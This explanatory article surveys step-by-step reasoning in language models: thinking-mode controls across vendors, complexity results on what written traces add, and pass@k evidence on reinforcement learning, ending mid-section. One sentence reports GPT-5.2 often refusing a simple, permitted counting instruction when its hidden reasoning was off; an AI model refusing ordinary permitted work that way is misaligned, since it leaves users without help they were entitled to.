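# What step-by-step reasoning adds to language model performance, and what it does not

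## How a language model writes out steps before it answers

Step-by-step reasoning is text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. The text may include a calculation, a plan, or a first attempt followed by a correction. Researchers call it a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. At first, users had to ask for it in the prompt. Since 2024, developers have trained models to produce it unasked, often at great length, and many models now have a setting that turns it on or off or adjusts its level. Developers commonly call the "on" setting "thinking mode". Its counterpart is direct mode, in which the model is meant to answer without a reasoning trace.

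Researchers assume the same basic mechanism but disagree about what the reasoning trace does. Some think the extra text lets the network do more computation. Others think training a model to reason mostly brings out abilities it already had. A third group warns that the written steps may not mean what they appear to mean, and a fourth compares answering directly and reasoning first to fast and slow thought in people.

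### Tokens, forward passes and sampling

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks or a few digits. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, often more than a hundred thousand, and a program called a tokeniser splits any text into tokens from that vocabulary. The splits can look arbitrary. For example, some tokenisers keep the number 349 whole, while others split it into three digits.

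The model itself is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose adjustable numbers, the weights, developers set during training. One run of the network over the text so far is a forward pass. The pass takes in the tokens and puts out a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how evenly the probability is spread. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the first rises to about 87 per cent. The software that runs the model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. This step is called sampling, and it is why the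 same question can get different answers on different runs.

The software adds the drawn token to the end of the text and runs the network again. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, describes reasoning in these models as this loop of repeated next-token prediction. A reasoning trace consists of ordinary tokens and has no separate channel. One forward pass produces each token, which then becomes input to every later pass in the same response.

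A little notation makes the role of the trace exact. Call the question x, the trace τ and the answer a. The probability that a model in thinking mode gives answer a is

P(a | x) = Σ P(τ | x) · P(a | x, τ)

with the sum over all traces the model might write. In words, the model draws a trace given the question, then draws an answer given the question and that trace. In an ideal direct mode τ is empty, and the answer depends on the question alone.

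### One problem, answered twice

Take a small problem. A hall has 17 rows of 24 seats, and people occupy 59 of them. How many seats are free?

A model that answers at once has to produce "349" as its next token (assuming a tokeniser that keeps the number whole). A single forward pass must turn 17, 24 and 59 into a set of probabilities in which 349 is the most likely. The product of 17 and 24 never appears in the text, so if the network computes it at all, it does so within that pass.

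A model that writes steps might produce this first:

17 × 20 = 340
17 × 4 = 68
340 + 68 = 408
408 − 59 = 349

The pass that produces 408 has both 340 and 68 in its input, so it only has to add them. By the time the model gives its final answer, 349 is already in the line above, and the last pass can copy it. Mistakes carry forward in the same way. If the model samples 58 instead of 68 in the second line, later passes use 58, and the results come out as 398 and then 339 unless the model writes another line that corrects the mistake.

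If each number and each sign counts as one token, the four lines contain 20 tokens and the answer adds one more. The stepwise response therefore takes 21 forward passes, instead of the one pass a direct answer takes. Real traces are much longer, and OpenAI gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

### From scratchpads to hybrid models

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Maxwell Nye and colleagues trained language models on examples that showed the intermediate steps before the answer. They called the space for these steps a scratchpad. For long addition, the steps listed the digits and carries; for a short computer program, they listed the value of each variable after each line. The method required such examples, and training on them changed the models' weights.

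Chain-of-thought prompting appeared in 2022. Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions in the prompt before the new question, and the model continued the pattern. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then replaced the worked solutions with one sentence, "Let's think step by step." Anand and colleagues credit these two papers with changing common practice from prompts that asked only for an answer to prompts that also drew out the steps. With both methods, the user controlled whether the model wrote out steps by how they worded the prompt.

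In September 2024, OpenAI previewed o1, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning to write a long trace before every answer without being prompted to. OpenAI kept the raw trace from users. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model of the same kind, along with its weights and an account of its training. Such systems are called reasoning models.

Reinforcement learning here needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a coding task with a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, each with its own trace. The program gives a reward r to each attempt, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

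A(i) = (r(i) − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success gets a value of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make tokens in attempts with positive values more probable and tokens in the other attempts less probable. For R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, DeepSeek rewarded only the correctness of the result and the layout of the output, and did not grade the steps. The kinds of text that tended to come before right answers became more common, and DeepSeek reported that the traces grew longer as training went on.

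A model that always writes a long trace is slow and expensive on easy questions. Hybrid models, which offer a thinking mode and a direct mode from one set of weights, appeared within weeks of R1. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3 family and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash followed in April.

### How developers build the switch

*HRBench* (2026), a benchmark for hybrid models, defines a thinking mode as a control on the number of trace tokens a model may write before its answer. The control can be a simple on/off switch, or it can take any value from zero to a maximum. Developers implement it in several ways, often combined in one product, that differ in who chooses the setting.

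The simplest way to switch step-by-step reasoning on or off is with a tag in the prompt. In the usual method, described in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), developers add control tokens to prompts and fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of the wanted output. Examples tagged "think" show a reasoning trace and then an answer, while those tagged "no think" show only the answer. After enough examples of both kinds, the tag shifts the probabilities of the next tokens towards one pattern or the other. Qwen3 works this way, and users choose a mode by adding the tag to their question. The two modes normally share all the model's weights. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) proposes separating them inside the network, using the control token to make a single routing decision that applies to every layer and every token of the response.

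An empty thinking block can also prompt a model to answer without first writing out its reasoning. A model trained to reason before answering opens its trace with one marker and closes it with another. The code that wraps around a model and prepares its prompts, called the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), can write both markers itself with nothing between them. The trace then already looks complete, so the model will most likely continue with an answer. The user, or more often the programmer who built the application, again makes the choice, though a model in direct mode may still reason in its visible answer.

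A user can limit the length of the trace by setting a token cap, though the model may stop well short of it. A hard cap stops the output when it reaches the limit. Anthropic and OpenAI both apply theirs to the trace and answer together, so a long trace can use up all the tokens. OpenAI warns that a customer may then pay for a response with no visible text, and recommends that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 2.5 models have a softer cap, a thinking budget that guides the length of the trace, and Google notes that the model may overshoot or undershoot it. When a Qwen3 trace reaches its limit, the harness inserts a sentence that breaks off the reasoning and closes the block, and the model answers from what it has written so far.

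Effort settings replace the number with a word such as "low" or "high". According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the company's software writes the level the user chooses into the prompt. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the level "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The level affects the trace, the visible answer and tool use. At any given level, the model adjusts how much it reasons to each question.

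A router chooses the mode so that the user doesn't have to. It is a separate model or program that reads the question before the main model starts writing. OpenAI added one to ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025 to send some messages to a fast model and others to a reasoning model.

Finally, a developer can let the main model choose whether to write a trace. In the simplest design, the model chooses when it samples the first token of its response, which is either the marker that opens a trace or the start of the answer. *HRBench* covers versions that rely on instructions alone and versions that need fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. One way to train the choice is to reward right answers and subtract a small penalty for every token, so that the model writes a trace only where traces tend to improve its answers enough to outweigh the penalty. The benchmark also covers models that switch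 partway through a response, starting in one mode and moving to the other when a signal appears in their partial output.

### The controls on offer in late 2026

Anthropic gives its customers two controls. One sets whether Claude thinks, and the other sets effort at one of five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh or max. The first now has fewer settings than it once did. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists older models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, on which the customer could switch thinking on with a token budget or leave it off. Claude Opus 5.5 accepts only "adaptive" thinking, in which the model decides whether to write a trace and how long to make it, and a request to disable thinking returns an error. According to Anthropic, Claude always thinks at xhigh and max, almost always at high, and may skip the trace on simple requests at medium and low. Customers can also make a trace less likely by ending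 a message with "Answer directly without deliberating."

OpenAI sets reasoning effort on one scale of seven values (from lowest to highest, "none", "minimal", "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max"), and each model supports its own subset. Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for programmers, records that models before GPT-5.1 did not support "none" and that GPT-5.1 used it as the default. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol do not accept it. A separate setting, pro mode, makes the model do more work for each answer at any effort level.

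The table lists the lowest and default settings for several models. The Google entries are from early September 2026, the DeepSeek entry is from late August, and the others are from November.

| Developer | Model | Lowest setting | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Low effort, adaptive thinking | Medium effort |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No trace before the answer | High effort |
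| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Thinking off | Medium effort |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol | Low effort | Medium effort |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Low level | High level |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low level | Medium level |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Budget of 0 tokens (off) | Model sets the amount |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash and V4 Pro | Thinking off | Thinking on, high effort |

The same label, such as "high", can mean quite different amounts of text on two models. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* presents the Gemini levels as relative guidelines, and Anthropic says that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5. The level that runs may also differ from the one requested. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* shows requests for low effort on V4 Pro and xhigh effort on V4 Flash both running at high, but its Chinese-language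 counterpart, *思考模式*, gives a different table in which a request for low runs at low.

Developers also differ in how much of the trace they show customers. DeepSeek returns the trace itself. Anthropic and Google return at most a summary, and Anthropic uses a different model to write it. OpenAI's programming interface does not return the raw trace. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all still charge for the full trace.

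### Accuracy, token cost and token budget

Experiments on thinking mode usually report accuracy, the share of questions on which the model's final answer is correct. A model that solves 18 of 30 competition problems has an accuracy of 60 per cent, regardless of whether the steps in its trace are correct. Since sampling makes results vary, careful experimenters ask the model each question several times and average the results.

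Token count is the number of tokens the model writes, including the trace. A token budget is a cap on that number, for one question or for a whole set. A model can stop well short of its budget, for example after 600 tokens when the cap is 10,000.

The cleanest way to test what a reasoning trace contributes is a same-weights comparison, which runs the same model with thinking on and with it off and changes nothing else. Researchers can do this with hybrid models whose thinking can be turned off. The documented settings for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra do not allow that, so outside researchers can only compare more thinking with less on those models.

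## The view that written steps add computation

A same-weights comparison can show whether a reasoning trace raises accuracy, but not why. One explanation comes from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time, memory or hardware they need. A single forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. Some problems need more, and writing steps lifts the limit. If this is right, a model that reasons in text can solve problems that it could not solve in one pass, whatever its weights.

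### The fixed depth of a forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets the calculation at one token's position draw on results from earlier positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result. Every layer works on the output of the layer below, so a network with 60 layers runs 60 rounds of processing before it scores the possible next tokens. Within a round, the hardware can process all the positions of a prompt at once, so a longer prompt adds parallel work but no extra rounds.

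The limited resource is therefore serial computation, meaning operations that cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Adding up 1,024 numbers requires little of it, because a computer with enough processors can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. No similar shortcut is known for squaring a number a thousand times, keeping only the remainder after division by some large number each time.

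Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds on the limit for Google's Gemma 3 models. They broke the forward pass into simple operations on at most two numbers and measured the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. For the smallest model they examined, with about a billion weights, the chain has at most 4370 + 8 · log₂ T operations, where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the text adds eight operations. At maximum length the bound is 4,490 operations, and for the 27-billion-weight model it is 11,662. A different arrangement of the operations might compute the same result with a shorter chain.

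Newer models are not much deeper than older ones, so added depth has not removed the limit. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that across models with public weights, the longest chain of computation that does not pass through ordinary text closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, who put the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

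### What a written token does

Inside a transformer, results move up through the layers and across to later positions, and only a sampled token carries them back to the bottom. The token comes from the top layer's output and enters the first layer on the next pass, so every layer can process it. A 60-layer model that writes 200 tokens before a one-token answer can therefore perform up to 201 × 60 = 12,060 rounds of computation in sequence.

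With a vocabulary of 100,000 entries, one token can carry at most about 17 bits, while the network's internal state at each position consists of thousands of numbers. Later passes can also read those internal states through attention, but only in layers above the one that produced them. A later pass can use a result from its first layer only if the result was written as a token.

This depends on the architecture. Sheffield and colleagues discuss experimental models that feed their internal state straight back into their first layer without turning it into a word. Such a model could do long serial computations without leaving a readable trace.

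### Five objects and a run of swaps

Suppose five objects, A to E, stand in a row, and each instruction in a list swaps the objects in two places. The task is to find their final order.

| Instruction | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Swap places 3 and 4 | B E D C A |
| Swap places 1 and 5 | A E D C B |
| Swap places 2 and 3 | A D E C B |
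| Swap places 4 and 5 | A D E B C |

A model that writes out the right-hand column has little to do in each pass. It reads the last order and the next instruction, then swaps two letters. A model that answers at once has to work out the final order from the instructions alone, and it can't just apply the instructions that mention place 1. There are only two of those, and applying them alone would put E there. The right answer is A, which moved through places 2 and 5 before returning to place 1.

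The model also can't combine the swaps in any order, as it could with the numbers in a sum. If the first two instructions change places, the row after them reads E A C D B instead of B E C D A. But it can merge neighbouring instructions into one larger rearrangement, then merge those, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds of merging, and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the length of the list, while the number of layers stays fixed. A network with enough layers can handle short lists in a single pass, but long enough lists will need more rounds than its layers can carry out, unless some cleverer method needs only a fixed number of rounds. Most complexity theorists think no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

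### The complexity classes and the open conjectures

The formal results describe what a transformer can do in terms of complexity classes, which are sets of problems that a particular kind of limited machine can solve. Several of these classes are defined using Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. In the table, n is the length of the input, and "polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of n.

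| Class | Machine that solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Polynomial-size circuits of fixed depth | Are all the bits 1? |
| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that take a majority vote | Is the number of 1s odd? |
| NC¹ | Two-input gates, depth proportional to log n | The five-object swaps |
| L | A computer with memory proportional to log n | Following a path with one exit from each point |
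| NL | The same, with the power to guess correctly | Is there a route between two points on a map of one-way streets? |
| P | A computer with polynomial time | What does this circuit output? |
| P/poly | Polynomial-size circuits, with a separate one for each input length | Everything in P, and more |

Each class contains the one above it. Mathematicians have proved that TC⁰ is larger than AC⁰, but not that NC¹, or even P, is larger than TC⁰, though both claims are widely believed.

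According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰. David Barrington proved in 1986 that if TC⁰ circuits, which have fixed depth and majority gates, could solve the swap problem, they could solve everything in NC¹. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this holds. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no single transformer can give the final order without written steps for lists of every length.

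### How much power a given number of steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how the number of tokens a transformer may write before answering affects which problems it can solve. A few tokens add little. A number proportional to the input length adds more, and a number polynomial in the input length is enough for every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

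| Steps allowed for an input of length n | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems in L |
| About n | Every regular language, and nothing beyond the context-sensitive languages |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

A regular language is a pattern that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can check in one reading. The swap problem is regular because five objects have only 120 possible orders. A context-sensitive language is a pattern that a machine can check if it is allowed to guess and its memory grows in proportion to the length of the input.

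Formally, write CoT(t(n)) for the problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) steps. TIME(t(n)) and SPACE(t(n)) are the problems that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can solve in about t(n) operations or with about t(n) cells of memory. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n)

and, ignoring logarithmic factors, that

CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²).

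To prove the left-hand inclusion, they built a transformer that writes one token for each operation of the Turing machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and the directions in which it moved. The transformer never copies out the machine's memory. To read a cell, it uses attention to add up the past moves, which gives the machine's current position, and then retrieves the latest token that records a write there. For the last inclusion, they used a Turing machine to simulate the transformer. The machine makes n + t(n) passes and looks back over up to n + t(n) positions in each, which gives the squared terms. If t(n) is polynomial, both bounds are polynomial, so the resulting class is exactly P.

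Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, reached a similar conclusion by way of circuits. In their construction each written token is the output of one gate. Attention fetches the values of the gate's two inputs, the feed-forward network combines them, and the model writes down the result for later gates to use. Since the gates of a circuit may form a single long chain, T written steps permit about T serial operations. In their notation,

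SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1].

The left side is the set of problems that circuits with about T(n) gates can solve. The right side lists the number of steps, the size of the network's internal vectors (proportional to log n) and the precision of its arithmetic (a constant number of bits). With polynomially many steps, the class is exactly P/poly. This class is larger than P because Li and colleagues allow a different transformer for each input length.

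They also explain why logarithmically many steps add so little. If each token can take two values, log₂ n tokens can form only n different traces. A parallel circuit can try all n at once and keep the one that is consistent, so generating the tokens in sequence gains nothing. With n tokens, there are 2ⁿ possible traces, which is far too many to try.

Some of these results are proven without relying on conjecture. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer with fixed depth and constant precision stays within AC⁰ if it writes no steps. AC⁰ is provably smaller than P/poly, so polynomially many steps let such a model solve problems it could not solve without them. For models whose precision grows with the input, the same conclusion depends on the assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems they can solve with steps. The claim that log n steps cannot determine whether a route exists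 on a map of one-way streets depends on the assumption that L and NL differ.

### Training small transformers on serial tasks

Li and colleagues then trained small transformers from scratch to see whether the gap appeared in practice. Three of their tasks are serial, as far as anyone knows: composing a list of rearrangements of five objects, repeatedly squaring a number and taking the remainder, and computing the output of a randomly generated circuit. The fourth, adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, is easy to do in parallel.

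Written steps could help only because they give a model more to learn from during training. To separate this effect from that of extra computation, the researchers included a control they called "hint". Models in this group predicted the same intermediate results but could not read them back before answering.

On the five-object task, models without written steps mostly scored about 20 per cent, which is what guessing would give. Models that wrote the intermediate orders did well. Written steps also greatly improved results on repeated squaring and circuits, especially for networks with few layers, and with them a single layer was enough for repeated squaring. On the parallel task, shallow networks in the hint group did well at moderate lengths, although written steps still helped with long inputs. These results are good evidence for the computational view because models in the hint group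 saw the same intermediate results in training and lacked only the chance to use them as input.

### How long the trace has to be

Even if a certain number of steps is enough for a task, a shorter trace might also work. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies the minimum length for an idealised transformer in which each attention head (one of several units that look back at earlier text) reads exactly one earlier position. Its simplest case is parity, the question of whether a string of n bits has an odd number of 1s. The paper proves that the trace for parity must grow at least in proportion to n.

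The proof fixes some of the input bits so that the attention heads attend to them. If the trace is much shorter than the input, fixing a limited number of bits determines every token of the trace, and therefore the answer, while many other bits can still vary. Parity depends on every bit, so changing one of the free bits changes the correct answer but not the model's. A row of meaningless dots is a poor substitute for real steps here because, in this model, it would have to be longer than any polynomial in n.

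Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, and the results were consistent with this. The models succeeded when the trace gave every running parity, or every second or third one, and failed when it skipped more. On graphs of 5 to 35 points, a model with a full trace was always right about whether a route existed. A model without a trace could only guess, except on very small graphs.

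Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, used a different idealisation, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO), which limits how much information can move through the network in one pass. If the input is cut at any point, the part after the cut receives only a short summary of the part before it, plus a few individual tokens that attention picks out. A summary of *a* bits can distinguish at most 2ᵃ different beginnings. If there are more beginnings than that, two must share a summary, and a suitable ending then makes their correct answers differ even though the model receives the same information in both cases. Tomlinson and colleagues extended this argument to every token of a trace.

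| Task | Trace must grow at least as | Trace that suffices | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n | Amiri and colleagues |
| Product of two n-digit binary numbers | n | n log n | Amiri and colleagues |
| Route in a graph with E edges and V points | E log V | E log V | Amiri and colleagues |
| Whether most of n bits are 1 | n | n log n | Tomlinson and colleagues |
| Whether two of n numbers sum to zero with the last one (in modular arithmetic) | n | n | Tomlinson and colleagues |
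| Route in a graph with E edges and V points | E | V² | Tomlinson and colleagues |

The two idealisations give different bounds for parity. Parity needs no trace under the BAPO model, because a single bit, odd or even, summarises everything before the cut. The bounds therefore depend on which bottleneck one takes to be real, and neither idealisation exactly describes a commercial system.

Tomlinson and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, which lets users turn reasoning off. Without reasoning, its accuracy on the last three tasks in the table soon fell to chance as instances grew from size 5 to 101. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, it was nearly perfect, and its token count grew roughly linearly with problem size. With hidden reasoning off, they then told the model to reason in its visible answer within a fixed number of words. On the matching and route tasks, 50 or 100 words closed only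 part of the gap in accuracy, while 200 were enough even at size 101. A token budget that works for small problems will therefore fail on larger ones of the same kind.

Some tasks need only a few written steps, even when the input is long. If each entry in a list points to another entry, five steps are enough to find where five jumps lead in a list of 10,000 entries.

### Two accounts of when splitting a task helps

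Steps might also help for reasons other than serial depth. Two papers from 2026 give statistical arguments that several small decisions can be easier to get right than one large one. Neither argument depends on how many layers the network has.

*When does Chain-of-Thought Help* (Wang, Dong and Lei, 2026) models reasoning as a Markov chain, a sequence of states in which each state sets the probabilities of the next. In this setup, the language model counts what follows each state in the prompt's worked examples and picks the most frequent outcome. An example with written steps shows all T transitions instead of only the first and last states. If every transition follows the same rule, one such example provides T observations of that rule, and the main term in the number of examples needed falls in proportion to 1/T. If each transition follows a different rule, the observations can't be pooled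 and this reduction disappears.

Noise increases the benefit of steps in the favourable case. The number of examples needed grows as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the probability of the right outcome and that of its nearest rival. In a two-state chain where each transition is correct 90 per cent of the time, the gap is 0.8 for one transition and 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, for five. Learning the end-to-end rule therefore takes about six times as many examples as learning one transition, not counting any saving from pooling. If the rules differ between steps, the end-to-end gap can be larger than the gap at a single step, and the stepwise method may then need more examples than direct answering.

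Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat answering as a choice among N possible answers. They argue that the error in such a choice grows as N^(2/d), where d measures how many independent dimensions the inputs vary along. A reasoning trace splits this choice into smaller ones. N is the product of the number of options at each step, but the total error is only the sum of the errors at each step.

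With d = 3 and N = 4,096, the error bound for a direct answer is 4,096^(2/3) = 256 in arbitrary units. Two choices among 64 options lower the bound to 32, and six choices among four options lower it to about 15. Twelve choices between two options raise it again, to about 19. The best number of options per step is e^(d/2), about 4.5 here, and splitting the task further raises the bound. For a task with four possible answers, splitting it into two yes-or-no steps raises the bound from 2.5 to 3.2, so on this account thinking can harm performance on small tasks.

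Nadgir and colleagues report one measurement consistent with this. On school mathematics problems, the open model Qwen3-32B was much less uncertain about each next token of a written solution than about the answer when it had to answer immediately. The exact optimum is less reliable because it is extremely sensitive to d. At d = 20, the same formula gives about 22,000 options per step.

### Objections and replies

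The proofs rely on simplified transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention and a modified way of scaling numbers between layers, and other constructions need implausibly precise arithmetic. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, came much closer to real transformers by showing that models with standard attention and rounded numbers can also imitate Turing machines by writing steps. Their networks must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length, so the result does not quite apply to a single fixed model.

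A more serious worry is that a theorem about what some set of weights could do doesn't show what training will find. Merrill and Sabharwal make this point about their own constructions. The worry applies to the claim that written steps let a model solve more problems, but not to the claim about what it can't do in one pass, because if no weights can solve a problem that way, no training method can find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) partly addresses the worry. It proves that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps, can teach a one-layer transformer to track a changing state by writing it down, on a problem believed to lie outside TC⁰. However, the task is artificial and the network is tiny, and large models don't always use a method available to them. When Tomlinson and colleagues turned off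 GPT-5.2's hidden reasoning and told it to count the 1s one at a time, it often refused or jumped to a wrong total.

Some of the best practical evidence also fits the depth theorems less well than it seems to. Parity, multiplication and majority all lie in TC⁰, so the theorems allow for a transformer that computes them in one pass, but trained models still struggle with them. Amiri and colleagues explain this for parity and multiplication with earlier work on sensitivity. When changing almost any part of the input can change the answer, only very finely tuned weights will compute it directly, and training rarely finds them. A trace replaces that function with many simple ones, each depending on a few tokens, so the steps make a computation that was already possible easy to learn.

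Many everyday requests need little serial work. Naming a capital city doesn't require a long chain of dependent operations, and even the smallest Gemma 3 model in the study has room for thousands of operations in a pass. The theorems also concern inputs that grow without limit, so they don't rule out a model learning to multiply 17 by 24 without written steps. Defenders of the computational view can accept all this, because their view implies that steps should make no difference when a task needs little serial work. Tomlinson and colleagues found two such tasks, finding the largest number in a list and checking whether two strings match. GPT-5.2 did both almost perfectly with reasoning off, and with reasoning on it used no more tokens as the inputs grew. On this view, reasoning should help most in tasks such as mathematics and logic, where each result depends on earlier ones, and should help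 little elsewhere.

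## The view that reasoning training brings out existing ability

The computational view explains why writing out steps can help, but not why reasoning models do so much better than the base models they are usually trained from. A base model is a network that has only learned to predict the next token in a large collection of text. It can also write out steps, and each step gives it the same extra computation, but it solves far fewer hard problems on the first attempt.

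One explanation is that the base model can already produce good reasoning traces but rarely does, and training makes them common. On this view, training mostly raises P(τ | x), the probability of trace τ given question x, for these traces. Researchers call this eliciting or amplifying an ability rather than creating one.

### Pass@k and its estimator

To test the idea, researchers need to know what a model can do in many attempts as well as in one. They use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

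pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 2 per cent of its tries. Its pass@1 is 2 per cent, its pass@8 is about 15 per cent and its pass@256 is about 99.4 per cent. If training raises its success rate to 60 per cent, pass@1 rises by 58 points and pass@256 by about half a point. The model then seems to have learned to solve the problem when judged on single attempts, but seems little changed when judged on 256.

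Experimenters don't know p, so they draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and count the number c that are correct. The standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n would all be wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) contains a proof that this estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated experiments. Putting c/n into the simpler formula gives results that are too low on average. With two correct answers in ten samples and k = 5, the simpler formula gives 67 per cent and the unbiased one 78.

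A benchmark score is the average over all its problems, so gains on some can hide losses on others. Take a benchmark with just two problems:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 2% | 60% |
| Success rate on problem B | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 1.5% | 30% |
| Average pass@256 | 95.9% | 50% |

The trained model is far ahead at k = 1, but the base model overtakes it at k = 48.

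### Comparing base and trained models at large k

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found such crossings on every benchmark they tried. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and compared each model with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). They also tested code generation and questions about images, mostly starting from models that had already had some fine-tuning. Both models in each pair got the same prompt, without worked examples.

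The trained models led when each model had one attempt per problem (k = 1). The base models caught up and then passed them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of scientific problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two models known for strong AIME results started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but also fell behind as k increased.

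Yue and colleagues also followed the 7-billion-weight model through its training on competition problems:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

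The two models could solve almost entirely the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. The base model also assigned the trained model's responses about the same probability as the responses it tended to write, though the researchers checked this on only two problems.

Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes correct traces easier to sample but adds no fundamentally new reasoning patterns. Distillation trains a model on traces written by a stronger one. Unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed above its base model all along the curve.

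The training algorithm may explain the limit. Group relative policy optimisation compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Yue and colleagues used groups of eight. If the model solves a problem 2 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of such groups contain no success, and at 0.1 per cent more than 99 per cent contain none. Meanwhile, updates from other problems keep changing the weights, and the rare correct traces can disappear. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on exactly these rarely solved problems. In its study of 3,000 prompts, keeping the model close to its base version on the prompts at risk of such losses preserved the rare correct traces.

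### Steering a base model without retraining it

Pass@k measures only final answers. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) instead looked inside the networks in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, and tried to make base models reason without changing their weights.

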